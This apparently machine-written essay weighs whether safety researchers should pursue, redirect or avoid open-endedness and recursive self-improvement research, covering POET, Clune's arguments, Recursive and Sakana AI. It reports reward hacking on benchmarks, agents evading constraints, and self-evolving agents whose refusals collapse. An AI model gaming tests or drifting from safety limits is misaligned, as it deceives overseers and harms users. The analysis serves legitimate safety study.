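# Whether Safety-Minded Researchers Should Pursue, Redirect or Avoid Open-Endedness Research

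## What open-endedness research is and what the choice about it involves

Open-endedness research is the attempt to build computer systems that keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. It grew out of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes recreated in software, and is modeled on biological evolution. Starting from something like a single cell, evolution produced photosynthesis, birds and human minds, and after billions of years it shows no sign of stopping. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) likened it to "a single run of a single algorithm that invented all of nature". Human imitations have been far more modest. In Tierra, a program that Thomas Ray described in 1991, self-copying pieces of code shared a computer's memory and evolved into parasites, and then into parasites of parasites. Stanley and colleagues wrote that even the better algorithms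 of 2017 stopped producing anything interesting within days of starting, because the domains they ran in offered a limited number of possibilities.

The field matters to people worried about AI risk because some of its leading researchers see it as a route to AI that exceeds human abilities. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued that an algorithm loosely modelled on evolution might well produce general AI (roughly, AI at least as smart as people) before conventional engineering does. He also called this line of research more dangerous than the conventional one. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), from a group at Google DeepMind, argues that any superhuman AI must be open-ended and devotes a full section to the hazards.

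### Directed and open-ended search

Most machine learning is directed search. A designer sets an objective, such as the accuracy of an image classifier, and an optimizer adjusts the system's parameters to raise the score. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) contrasts this with open-ended search, in which the designer sets up conditions for a creative process and sees what emerges. Such a search rewards novelty, diversity or mere survival, and it keeps what it finds as stepping stones to later discoveries.

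The argument for giving up the objective is that pursuing an ambitious goal directly can lead away from it. Clune points out that paying engineers to heat food a little faster each year would not have produced the microwave oven, since the technology came out of radar. An evolutionary program that selects for speed will likewise discard a precursor of wings, because a partial wing does not increase speed. In novelty search, an algorithm by Stanley and Joel Lehman, the program breeds from whichever candidates behave least like their predecessors, regardless of performance. Stanley and colleagues report that this produced walking in simulated two-legged robots that at first could not walk, and that the gaits were on average better than those from a program that bred the best walkers.

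A fuller worked example is POET, the algorithm that Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built to invent problems and solve them in the same run. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. The solutions are small neural networks, each of which steers a two-legged walker across one course. A run begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

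1. Make new courses by randomly altering existing ones whose walkers already do well. Keep a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current walkers, and give priority to the most unusual.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Periodically try walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The second step is ordinary directed search. The whole process is open-ended because nobody chose the courses and a skill can move between them. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400 the program made a version of the flat course with small stumps, and a copy of the crouching walker kept tripping on them. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 it transferred back to the flat course and replaced the crouching walker,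 and after further training it scored 349 there. The crouching walker, given the same amount of computation, scored 309 and never stood up.

Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to solve them by directed search alone. A course counts as solved at a score of 230. On three courses, one with wide gaps, one with rugged ground and one with high stumps, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacle, since a fall loses 100 points and standing still loses none. The researchers also trained walkers on a graded series of courses, from flat ground up to the target, with the same computing budget that POET had used. That often worked for the easiest class of targets but failed for the harder ones. When transfer between courses was switched off, POET itself solved none of the courses in the hardest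 class.

These comparisons are somewhat biased in POET's favor, because the test courses were ones it had happened to solve. The paper acknowledges that nobody could have given POET a particular course and relied on it to find a solution. The range of possible courses was also small, since a handful of numbers describes each one, and Hughes and colleagues point out that POET must stop producing anything new once its walkers can cross them all. Still, the result is good evidence for the narrower claim that some problems can be solved by an indirect route that no one would have planned.

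### A definition that depends on an observer

Researchers disagreed for decades about what counts as open-ended, partly because novelty seems to depend on who is judging it. Hughes and colleagues therefore define open-endedness relative to an observer, who watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts of any kind, such as pictures, proofs or trained agents. At time $t$, the observer has a model built from the artifacts seen so far. $\ell(t,T)$ is the error this model makes in predicting the artifact that arrives at a later time $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in the system.

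The system shows novelty if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's model at time $t$ and pick any later artifact. A harder one to predict will always come after it.

The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

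A system is open-ended for an observer if the artifacts it produces keep surprising the observer but make sense in retrospect, meaning that an observer who has seen more of the system's history can better predict any given artifact.

Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first shows uniform random noise. Once an observer has learned the statistics of the noise, later images are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the output isn't novel. The second occasionally switches to a new channel with its own arbitrary statistics. Each switch is a surprise, but the output isn't learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

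AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, meets both conditions for open-endedness, novelty and learnability. The artifacts in this case are the successive versions of the program as it trained by playing against itself. Its play was novel to expert players, who found its winning moves improbable, and later versions beat even a player who had studied the earlier ones. It was also learnable, because experts could improve by studying it. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer, however. Someone who already knew perfect play would never be surprised by AlphaGo, and an average amateur would at some point stop being able to learn from its games. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stayed open-ended for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

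AlphaGo had one fixed objective, to win. The definition therefore classifies a system by what it produces, not how it searches, so directed search can produce open-ended output, at least for a while and for some observers. It is best to use "open-endedness" for the property and "open-ended search" for the method.

The definition has become fairly standard, and Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) use it to analyze risks in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. Hughes and colleagues call their own learnability condition strict, since a single stretch of history that fails to help the observer violates it, and they suggest a probabilistic version. They don't count a language model trained on a fixed dataset as open-ended, because an observer who had mastered the dataset would have nothing left to learn. If a system's products become too advanced for humans to understand,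 humans can no longer learn from it, so it stops being open-ended for them and falls outside the definition just when it becomes most worrying for safety.

### From obstacle courses to algorithms that generate AI

POET was a first step in a larger plan. Clune describes most AI research as a "manual" path: people discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and someone must eventually fit them together. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much as possible of this for itself. It rests on three pillars:

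1. learning the architecture, meaning the layout of the neural network
2. learning the learning algorithm, the rule by which the network changes with experience
3. generating the training environments, in a suitable order and with their own measures of success

Research on the first two pillars went back decades, but there was almost none on the third, which Clune thought was the hardest. POET belongs to the third pillar, and its limits show the difficulty. If a program can choose from a rich enough space of environments, nearly all of them will be impossible, trivial or dull.

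Language models eased this problem in two ways. First, they propose better variations. Random changes to a computer program mostly break it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random changes with edits suggested by a language model trained on code, including records of how programmers revise their work. The edits therefore resembled ones a person might make. Together with an algorithm that stores the best find of each kind, the model produced hundreds of thousands of working programs that each built a walking robot in a simulated world that was not in the model's original training data.

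Language models can also judge what is worth exploring. Earlier researchers wrote formulas for novelty, but their programs exploited them by producing endless trivial variations. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, used a language model instead, reasoning that it had learned what people find interesting from what they write. In one experiment, set in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, they mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Their program favoured tasks on which the agent was making progress, then cut the weight of any task the model labelled boring to a thousandth. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on tasks picked at random or by progress alone. This was a fairly easy test of the model's judgment, since the boring tasks were numerical repeats of the good ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead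 of one. But the model replaced a formula nobody had managed to write, and Hughes and colleagues built much of their case on using language models for variation and selection within an open-ended algorithm that handles accumulation.

### How this differs from recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then does the same. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing ever better machines. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky later used the term more strictly, requiring that the system get better at making improvements and not just at its tasks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for a loop that includes people, several AI agents and automated tests, rather than a single program rewriting itself, provided that the gains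 of each round add to the capacity for the next.

An open-ended process need not improve itself or produce an AI. POET's method of inventing courses did not change during a run, and Clune mentions an algorithm that composes new music for ever without producing an AI. Self-improvement also doesn't require open-ended search. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial, so its search is purely directed.

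Researchers use "open-ended" in more than one sense. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed external test. They use "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for the rarer ambition of a system that also changes the standards for judging its own progress. Hughes and colleagues define "open-ended" differently, so evidence about one sense does not necessarily apply to the other.

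Since 2024 researchers have often pursued self-improvement and open-ended exploration together. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and stores the variants in an archive, from which later variants branch. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended it so that the agent could also rewrite the procedure it uses to propose changes. They report little or no progress when they removed either the self-improvement or the open-ended exploration, so the archive contributed to the progress in these experiments. The underlying language model and the tests stayed fixed, however, and the researchers do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up without limit.

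### The safety worry and the three options

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. One common failure is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt, and so punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. In this case, the designer at least has a faulty measure to repair.

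In open-ended search, the designer sets the conditions but does not choose the products. The incentive built into the search is only a guess about what will prove productive, and agents that emerge from it may have aims of their own. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who use birth control. Clune fears that a simulated world of ruthless competition could breed a capable AI that is also violent and deceptive, because those traits helped it win. Sheth and colleagues add that a system that passes a safety check today may not stay safe, since it keeps changing. They rightly grant that novelty and learnability alone do not make a system dangerous, since one that endlessly composed new melodies would meet the definition of open-endedness and be harmless. The concern applies when the search produces agents, or when its products can act on the world. Stanley and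 colleagues saw hope in the designer's indirect control, since it might be easier to design a world in which cooperation flourishes than to write human values down as a formula. Both the fear and the hope were conjectures when published.

People who take the worry seriously have three broad options.

- **Pursue.** Build open-ended systems and make them more capable, usually with precautions such as a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Clune took this course, partly in the belief that society would go down the path anyway, and Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman proposed a programme of safety research to go with it.
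- **Redirect.** Take the methods and aim them at safety problems. A search that finds many different gaits for a robot can also look for many different prompts that make a chatbot misbehave.
- **Avoid or slow.** Stay out of the work, or try to delay it until protective research has caught up.

The borders between these options are not sharp. Sheth and colleagues ask in one place for safety work before "large-scale deployment", which would let research continue, and in another for safety work before "further development", which would delay it.

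A person, a laboratory, a funder or a government can pursue, redirect or avoid open-endedness research, but each would do so differently. A doctoral student avoids the field by choosing another topic. A laboratory can build a system and withhold the code, or decline to build it. A funder can pay only for defensive uses, or make containment a condition of the grant. A government can do any of this with public money, and can also impose rules on people who disagree. Someone might favor different options for different actors. For example, they might think it pointless to abstain alone, because others would do the same work, but still want a government to slow everyone at once.

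## Why some researchers build open-ended systems they consider dangerous

Some of the earliest and most specific warnings about open-ended search came from people who build it. The clearest example is Jeff Clune, who devoted a section of his 2019 proposal for AI-generating algorithms to why they might be more dangerous than AI built by hand, and then asked society to invest more in them.

### Clune's argument in 2019

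Clune worried most that general AI might arrive in a sudden jump. On the manual path, people have to assemble it part by part, so they would probably see it coming. An AI-generating algorithm is by design an attempt to start a runaway process. It might do little for years, until someone combined the right ingredients with an amount of computation that had previously achieved nothing. Clune compared this to the science fiction story in which a scientist starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find that it has created sentient life. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress first. But he would not rule out a jump when nobody thought success was near, and the first person to succeed might find out only afterwards.

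Clune also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI that emerged from such a process. A related fear is that ruthless simulated competition would breed a violent or deceptive AI. Clune argued that if such competition were a faster way to produce AI, or if people merely believed it was, some organizations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

The last worry was that the resulting system would be harder to understand than one built piece by piece, whose builder has some idea of what each piece does. Clune conceded that this difference might be small, since researchers already struggled to understand neural networks far smaller than the ones general AI would need. He wrote that safety depends on how well people understand AI around the time it becomes very powerful, since understanding it years later doesn't help.

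Clune raised another concern, which doesn't depend on anyone losing control. The evolution of human intelligence involved an enormous amount of animal suffering, and a simulated version might involve the same if artificial agents can feel. He asked whether society should ban algorithms that cause such suffering, and left the question open.

Why, then, tell people about this path and urge them to work on it? Clune gave three reasons:

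1. Technological advances do more good than harm on balance.
2. Society is better off knowing about the path and its dangers than leaving the knowledge to a few experts.
3. If this is the fastest path to general AI, society will take it. Clune struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity had not invented soon after it became able to.

Clune qualified the first reason, writing that this technology "is very different and could prove an exception to the rule". The second is a reason for publishing a warning, not for building anything. From the third, he concluded only that people should learn about the risks and organize to reduce them. He based his call for more investment on a separate judgment, stated in his conclusion, that the benefits of possibly getting general AI sooner outweigh the risks of getting it this way. Given that judgment, he argued, even a 1–5% chance that this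 path would produce general AI first justified a corresponding share of resources, and the field was receiving far less.

This judgment is harder to defend than a general optimism about AI. Clune thought the manual path might also reach general AI, so most of what general AI could do for people doesn't count in favor of AI-generating algorithms in particular. Their specific benefits are getting general AI earlier and a few extras that Clune hoped for, such as a wide variety of artificial minds to study, and these have to be weighed against the added danger. Someone could share all of Clune's hopes for AI and still prefer the slower route that people understand better. The main argument against that preference is the third reason, that staying on the slow path doesn't avoid the danger if somebody will take the fast one anyway. Inevitability therefore seems more important to the argument than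 its place at the end of the list suggests.

### What had changed by 2026

In 2026 Clune was a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that works on self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he explains the decision to readers who share his concerns, telling them, "I am one of you." He has thought about the question for over a decade and has lost sleep over it. He also co-wrote an article in *Science* that called on humanity to prioritize AI safety, and he has advised governments on AI risks.

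His reasons overlap with the ones from 2019, but they are not the same.

| Reason | 2019 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | Technology usually does more good than harm, but this could be an exception | Superintelligence is likely to be "massively net beneficial" |
| Inevitability | Hard to imagine that society would pass up the path if it is the fastest | Humanity will make self-improving AI |
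| Public knowledge | Society is better off knowing | No longer among the reasons |
| Uses for safety | Not among the reasons | The same methods can make AI development safer |

Clune once argued for the benefits of AI by appealing to the record of technology in general. He now describes parents losing children to leukemia and people watching their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease. He writes that superintelligence could cure all diseases and should create abundance without further damage to ecosystems. He expects disruption along the way and thinks society must rethink how it shares resources.

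This is a serious moral consideration, since delay also leads to deaths. But Clune does not quantify the benefits or the risks, and he concludes that the benefits "are more likely to outweigh the risks". One could agree and still find the remaining chance of disaster too high for an irreversible step. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that anyone can weigh the two, and argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. Conitzer is writing about recursive self-improvement in general, not open-ended search. His doubt also counts against confident pessimism, though it is arguably a bigger problem for those who want to start the process.

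In 2019, Clune treated the technology's inevitability as a reason to inform people and prepare. He now draws a stronger conclusion, that it is also a reason to take part in the work. He wants the best minds on the technology, "especially those who care about AI safety", though he respects those who decline. This conclusion assumes that a careful newcomer improves the outcome enough to outweigh the harm of making the technology arrive sooner. Clune doesn't argue for that assumption in the essay.

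Clune's 2026 case includes a new claim that open-ended search is itself a safety tool, where the 2019 case included safety research only as a duty that came with the work. He points to Rainbow Teaming and two similar methods, which automatically look for surprising abilities and failures in existing models so that developers can fix them. That is a good reason to develop such tools, but it doesn't show that anyone has to build a self-improving system to have them. A reader could accept the claim and still choose to redirect the methods instead of building such a system.

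Clune still writes that open-ended algorithms carry unique risks because they are creative and can surprise people, but he no longer mentions his earlier worries about the suffering of simulated agents and the sudden jump. Leaving out the jump matters because he promises that Recursive will scale up its safety work "as needed as the technology becomes ever more powerful". That plan is reasonable if people can see the technology becoming more powerful, but in the scenario he described in 2019, the scientist finds out only afterwards, when it is too late to add the safety work that was needed.

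### Safety and open-endedness "in tandem"

Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind when they published in 2024, defended the work on different grounds. They argued that researchers should pursue safety and open-endedness together, partly because the right safeguards may depend on a system's design. More ambitiously, they claimed that the main safety problems would also keep the technology from working.

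People need to understand and steer an open-ended system for it to be useful as well as safe. If they can't understand what it produces, they can't oversee it, and it is no longer open-ended for them. Without direction, a system exploring all of mathematics may end up proving obscure theorems, and one exploring proteins may produce endless useless ones. Users therefore need some way to steer it, as does anyone worried about harm. Hughes and colleagues treat solutions to these problems as "minimum specifications", and write that researchers should not be striving to build a powerful system without them.

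They suggest that researchers could use AI to explain the inner workings of AI, design systems whose purpose is to teach their observers, or let human feedback drive the search. A full solution would also have to bring unexpected and possibly important discoveries to people's attention. They admit that nobody yet knows how to direct an open-ended system effectively while keeping it open-ended.

If safety and usefulness coincided, ordinary commercial motives would lead developers to do much of the work needed to make these systems safe. Relying on this has at least three problems.

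**A system can be useful without being learnable.** Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Once their memory is full, they start forgetting earlier articles, and a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. The sequence is then no longer learnable for them, but Wikipedia is as useful as before because they can look things up. Similarly, an amateur who can learn nothing more from AlphaGo could still use it to win games.

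A reliable check can also stand in for understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used its model Claude to shorten a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. At 50 lines to a page, the first version would fill about 350,000 pages. Nobody had to read them to know that the theorem was true. The effort to shorten the proof suggests that people do want something closer to readable, but the result was valuable before they had it. (This is an example from AI in general, not from open-ended search.)

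Commercial pressure may even work against understanding, because automated AI research appeals to buyers in large part for its speed. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that such research produces too much information too quickly for human oversight to work.

Tim Rocktäschel's career shows the tension. He co-wrote the 2024 paper and later co-founded Recursive with Clune and others. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, he draws on the writer Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it. Recursive aims to break through the barrier by fully automating the scientific method. This need not contradict the 2024 paper, because an automated scientist might also condense the new knowledge into a form people can absorb. Hughes and colleagues note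 that human technology already depends on compressing knowledge until it fits in our collective memory. But someone would have to build that ability deliberately, because faster discovery doesn't provide it.

People can understand an artifact perfectly well and still be harmed by it. A recipe for a new nerve agent could be surprising, easy to learn from and deadly, and being easy to learn from would make it more dangerous. Hughes and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they list the dangers of dual-use discoveries, which can serve good or harmful ends, under a separate heading from human understanding. They also discuss agents that pursue the wrong goal, disruption to society, and trouble when systems that are safe on their own interact, all of which can remain dangers even when people can follow what the system is doing.

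**An observer may learn to predict the wrong features of an artifact.** The observer chooses which features to predict. Suppose an engineer watches a system write a series of programs and tracks only how fast they run. If the engineer's predictions of speed keep improving, the system counts as learnable for that engineer, even if the programs also send data to an outside server. The definition doesn't require the observer to check for that.

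A weaker claim still holds. Developers have a commercial reason to make open-ended systems steerable, because customers won't pay for output that nobody can steer towards what they want. Developers have less commercial reason to understand how these systems work, and little to prevent customers from misusing a system that works as intended. The point about design holds independently, since it may well be hard to develop safeguards for an open-ended system without knowing how it works.

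### What the laboratories have promised

Recursive, run by former Salesforce chief scientist Richard Socher, is the largest bet on this approach. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million* (2026), the company launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion. It had fewer than 30 employees and no product at the time. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led the round with the investment firm Greycroft, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested. In July 2026, Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud (Amazon, 2026).

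On its home page, Recursive describes open-ended, recursively self-improving AI as the fastest path to superintelligence. In a two-sentence safety statement on the same page, the company promises to "prioritize safety" throughout and says it must make sure the system helps humanity flourish by maximizing the benefits while reducing risks. The Amazon announcement describes AI that experiments on "how to safely improve itself", but includes no safety terms. Neither text names an outside evaluator, a capability level at which the company would pause, or a way of containing the system.

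Recursive has published more about a narrower problem, how to tell whether an improvement found by an AI system is real. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It set records on three benchmarks, two for training small language models and one for making code run efficiently on graphics chips. Before counting an improvement as real, the company checks it for random variation and reward hacking. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts to cheat on all three benchmarks. On the chip benchmark, some submissions stored earlier outputs for reuse or exploited the way the test measured time. Recursive made its automated checks stricter and used feedback from people and AI to improve them as the search became more capable.

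This fits the "in tandem" argument. The company has a strong commercial reason to catch fake speedups, which are worthless to it, but no comparable reason to catch real speedups that make a system more dangerous.

It isn't clear how far Clune's worries represent the company. In an interview with Thought Economics, Socher dismissed the usual disaster scenarios as an odd mixture of "superintelligence and super stupidity", and said it was unclear why greater intelligence would make AI want to kill everyone. He expects AI to favor defenders. Any system has a fixed number of weak points, he argued, and the cost of attacking each one is falling towards zero, so a defender can try every attack first and protect against it. But a defender who finds a weakness may not be able to fix it. The assumption that weak points are finite also seems to conflict with the company's goal of building machines that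 never run out of new ideas, because if it succeeds, some of those ideas could be new attacks.

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, opened a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in June 2026. Its announcement describes past failures more specifically than Recursive's home page does. In two years of building such systems, the company saw evolutionary loops drift away from the conditions they were meant for, self-modifications pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents find shortcuts around their constraints. Sakana AI calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement and commits the lab to publishing openly.

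Those are problems of reliability and control, less severe than the runaway process Clune fears. Sakana AI also wants self-improvement to work with modest computing power, so that countries and institutions without huge data centers can build their own systems. It hopes this will make exponential self-improvement a public good instead of something a single winner controls. That would spread power more widely, but more groups would have to be careful, and a government could no longer slow the work just by watching a few large data centers. Open publication has a similar drawback, since it lets outsiders copy the methods as well as check them.

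The 2024 paper is still the main statement from Google DeepMind's open-endedness researchers. Its minimum specifications are more demanding than anything on Recursive's home page, but they are a research agenda rather than company policy. Hughes and colleagues don't set a measurable threshold for meeting the specifications or a procedure for handling systems that fail to meet them.

### The founders' financial interest

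Clune's equity in Recursive doesn't explain his view that building these systems is right. He reached the same basic conclusion in 2019, seven years before the company emerged, while he worked at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. At the time, he described raising some of these issues as risky for his career. In his case, this answers the obvious objection that people who have raised $650 million to build something will tend to conclude that building it is right.

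The reply is less convincing for the parts of his view that have changed. Between 2019 and 2026, Clune dropped the caveat that this technology might be an exception and became more certain that self-improving AI is inevitable. He also acquired a financial stake in that period. There is an innocent explanation for at least his greater certainty. The Next Web points out that the largest AI laboratories were by then using their own models to speed up their research, which made inevitability much easier to believe. We can't tell from the two texts how much each factor contributed, and in any case the arguments should be judged on their premises.

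The financial interest matters more for what happens next. The Next Web observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI to assist their research but make their money by selling models, whereas Recursive is betting that the self-improvement loop is the product. A laboratory with other products could stop a self-improvement project and carry on, but Recursive would be stopping its main business. Clune promises to scale up safety work "as needed", but the people who decide what is needed will be those with the most to lose from a pause.

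## The case that safety researchers must build open-ended systems themselves

Clune's case for building open-ended systems depends on the benefits of AI and on the belief that someone will build them anyway. A person who doubts both might still accept a different argument, that nobody will learn to make these systems safe without making some. It has four premises:

1. Open-ended systems fail in ways that directed ones do not.
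2. Nobody can derive those failures on paper.
3. Small systems show the failures early and cheaply.
4. People outside the field cannot shape its norms or designs.

Most of this case comes from Ecoffet and colleagues, who did the work at Uber and discuss open-ended search explicitly. They hedge often and make few confident recommendations. They don't claim that outsiders are powerless, but the argument depends on something like that claim, since otherwise safety researchers could let others build the systems and then study the results.

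### Three levels at which goals can diverge

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. They illustrate this with human evolution, imagining that someone set it up to produce a beneficial general intelligence.

| Level | Directed search for an image classifier | Human evolution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal objective: what the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt | A classifier that works well | A beneficial general intelligence |
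| Explicit incentives: the pressure the algorithm applies | Higher accuracy | Survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives: the goals of the agents that emerge | None, since a classifier pursues nothing | Hunger, sexual desire and so on |

A designer who uses directed search can usually turn the ideal objective directly into a score. Evolution's explicit incentives, to survive and reproduce, are much further from the ideal because they don't include intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended search to someone who regulates an economy.

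The agents' own goals can then drift from the explicit incentives. Hunger kept people alive when food was scarce. Because that desire persisted after the environment changed, more people in rich countries now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

Ecoffet and colleagues think this divergence is partly good. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people can also use it to question their desires and pursue love, justice or knowledge instead of having as many children as possible. On this view, most of what people value exists because humans diverged from evolution's incentives. A safety programme that tied agents tightly to the explicit incentives might therefore prevent the best outcomes as well as the worst.

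That point is interesting but not very reassuring, because the people who judge that human values turned out well are using those same values to judge. A designer who had wanted humans to reproduce as much as possible would see a loss of control, and an AI with the same freedom could reject its designers' purposes too. Ecoffet and colleagues note that the prospects may be better if there are objective moral truths on which rational agents converge, though philosophers dispute this.

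The three levels only partly support the premise that open-ended systems fail in distinctive ways. Ecoffet and colleagues adapted them from earlier work on AI safety in general, and agents trained towards a fixed reward can also acquire goals of their own. Open-ended systems differ mainly in how loosely the explicit incentive is tied to the designer's wishes. This matters in practice because, as Sheth and colleagues point out, most existing safety frameworks assume structured tasks with fixed objectives. Without a fixed objective, an evaluator has less to check an agent against.

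### What became of the 2020 experiments

Ecoffet and colleagues wanted to study control in "low-stakes but representative systems" before the problem became critical. Three of their proposals are specific enough to pursue.

To fork a run, the experimenter runs a search for a fixed time, saves its state and starts several copies from that state. Each copy gets a different random seed, the number that determines a program's chance events. If the copies produce very different results, the outcome depends heavily on chance after the fork and will be hard to predict.

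Biologists and artificial-life researchers had already tried versions of this. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes the best-known case, where researchers restarted the evolution of *E. coli* from frozen samples. Bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, because they already had mutations that made this ability easier to evolve.

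Ferguson and Lalejini then ran a computer version in full. They evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to sort numbers into small, large or neither, and only three populations found a perfect solution. For those three, they restarted evolution 100 times from each generation before the solution, using new random seeds. In one population, the share of restarts that succeeded jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best program's score stayed at 75%. By generation 57 almost every restart succeeded, although the original population didn't find the solution until generation 75.

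The paper doesn't present this as safety research, but if the outcome had been a dangerous ability instead of a correct answer, someone watching only the scores would have missed the moment when it became likely.

But the study doesn't settle Ecoffet and colleagues' question. The programs had one fixed problem to solve, so this was directed search. Replays also work only in hindsight, and they take a lot of computation. Three small populations needed roughly 37,000 restarts. Ferguson and Lalejini say it is still unknown whether lessons from one population apply to another.

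Other researchers have compared independent runs without forking them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that fight for control of a simulated computer, each of which had to beat its predecessors. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the programs' behaviour became somewhat more alike over time, while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was so weak that it showed up only in statistics over many runs. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs that had to evolve their own way of copying themselves came to perform the same task by different routes in different runs. When the researchers built the copying in, most runs took the same route.

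Language models may make runs more alike. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had a model repeatedly alter the same starting program in 120 separate chains, with no selection. The chains kept returning to a small number of programs. So the results of an open-ended search may be easier to forecast than this literature's emphasis on chance suggests, at least when one language model proposes all the changes.

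**Learning a controller.** The experimenter specifies the desired outcome exactly, and a second learning system, the controller, uses that specification to set the incentives for an open-ended search. After each run, the experimenter scores the search's products against the specification, and the controller adjusts. It might, for example, learn to direct breeding in an artificial-life world. Success would show that open-ended search can be steered in principle, though designers would still have to write down what they want. It is unclear whether anyone has trained such a controller since 2020. One obstacle may be that each adjustment requires a full run of the search.

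**Selective discovery** aims to find good things without ever trying catastrophic ones. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark based on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible products into niches and stores the best candidate for each. The search algorithm is given lists of wanted and forbidden niches, and can choose which stored candidates to breed from. It succeeds if it fills the wanted niches with high-scoring candidates without ever producing a high-scoring candidate for a forbidden one. In a simpler and stricter version, the algorithm must find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes the robot into a wall.

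The search has to recognize a bad candidate before evaluating it, which is difficult. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) gives the example of a robot that loses points for breaking a vase. The penalty is correct, but the robot has to break vases in training to learn about it. The paper concludes that some human oversight may be unavoidable. Sheth and colleagues propose restricting a search to behaviours close to those already known to be safe, which would presumably limit how novel its discoveries could be. No run of the selective discovery benchmark itself appears to have been published.

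### Safety drift in self-evolving agents

Much more evidence has come from language-model agents that change themselves as they work, by saving memories, writing tools, rearranging their workflow or retraining the underlying model. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists attacks, benchmarks and defences. Most of the agents in the studies below improve at set tasks, so the results are about self-improvement, and only some of them apply to open-ended search.

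Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, named the problem "misevolution" and looked for it in all four kinds of change. After one coding agent built up a memory of useful strategies over three rounds of ordinary software tasks, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share for which it produced harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

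Drift could also be abrupt. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. In another test, an automated method optimized an agent's workflow for coding, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked innocuous, generated three answers and picked one. The selection step favored detailed answers, which do more harm when the request is harmful.

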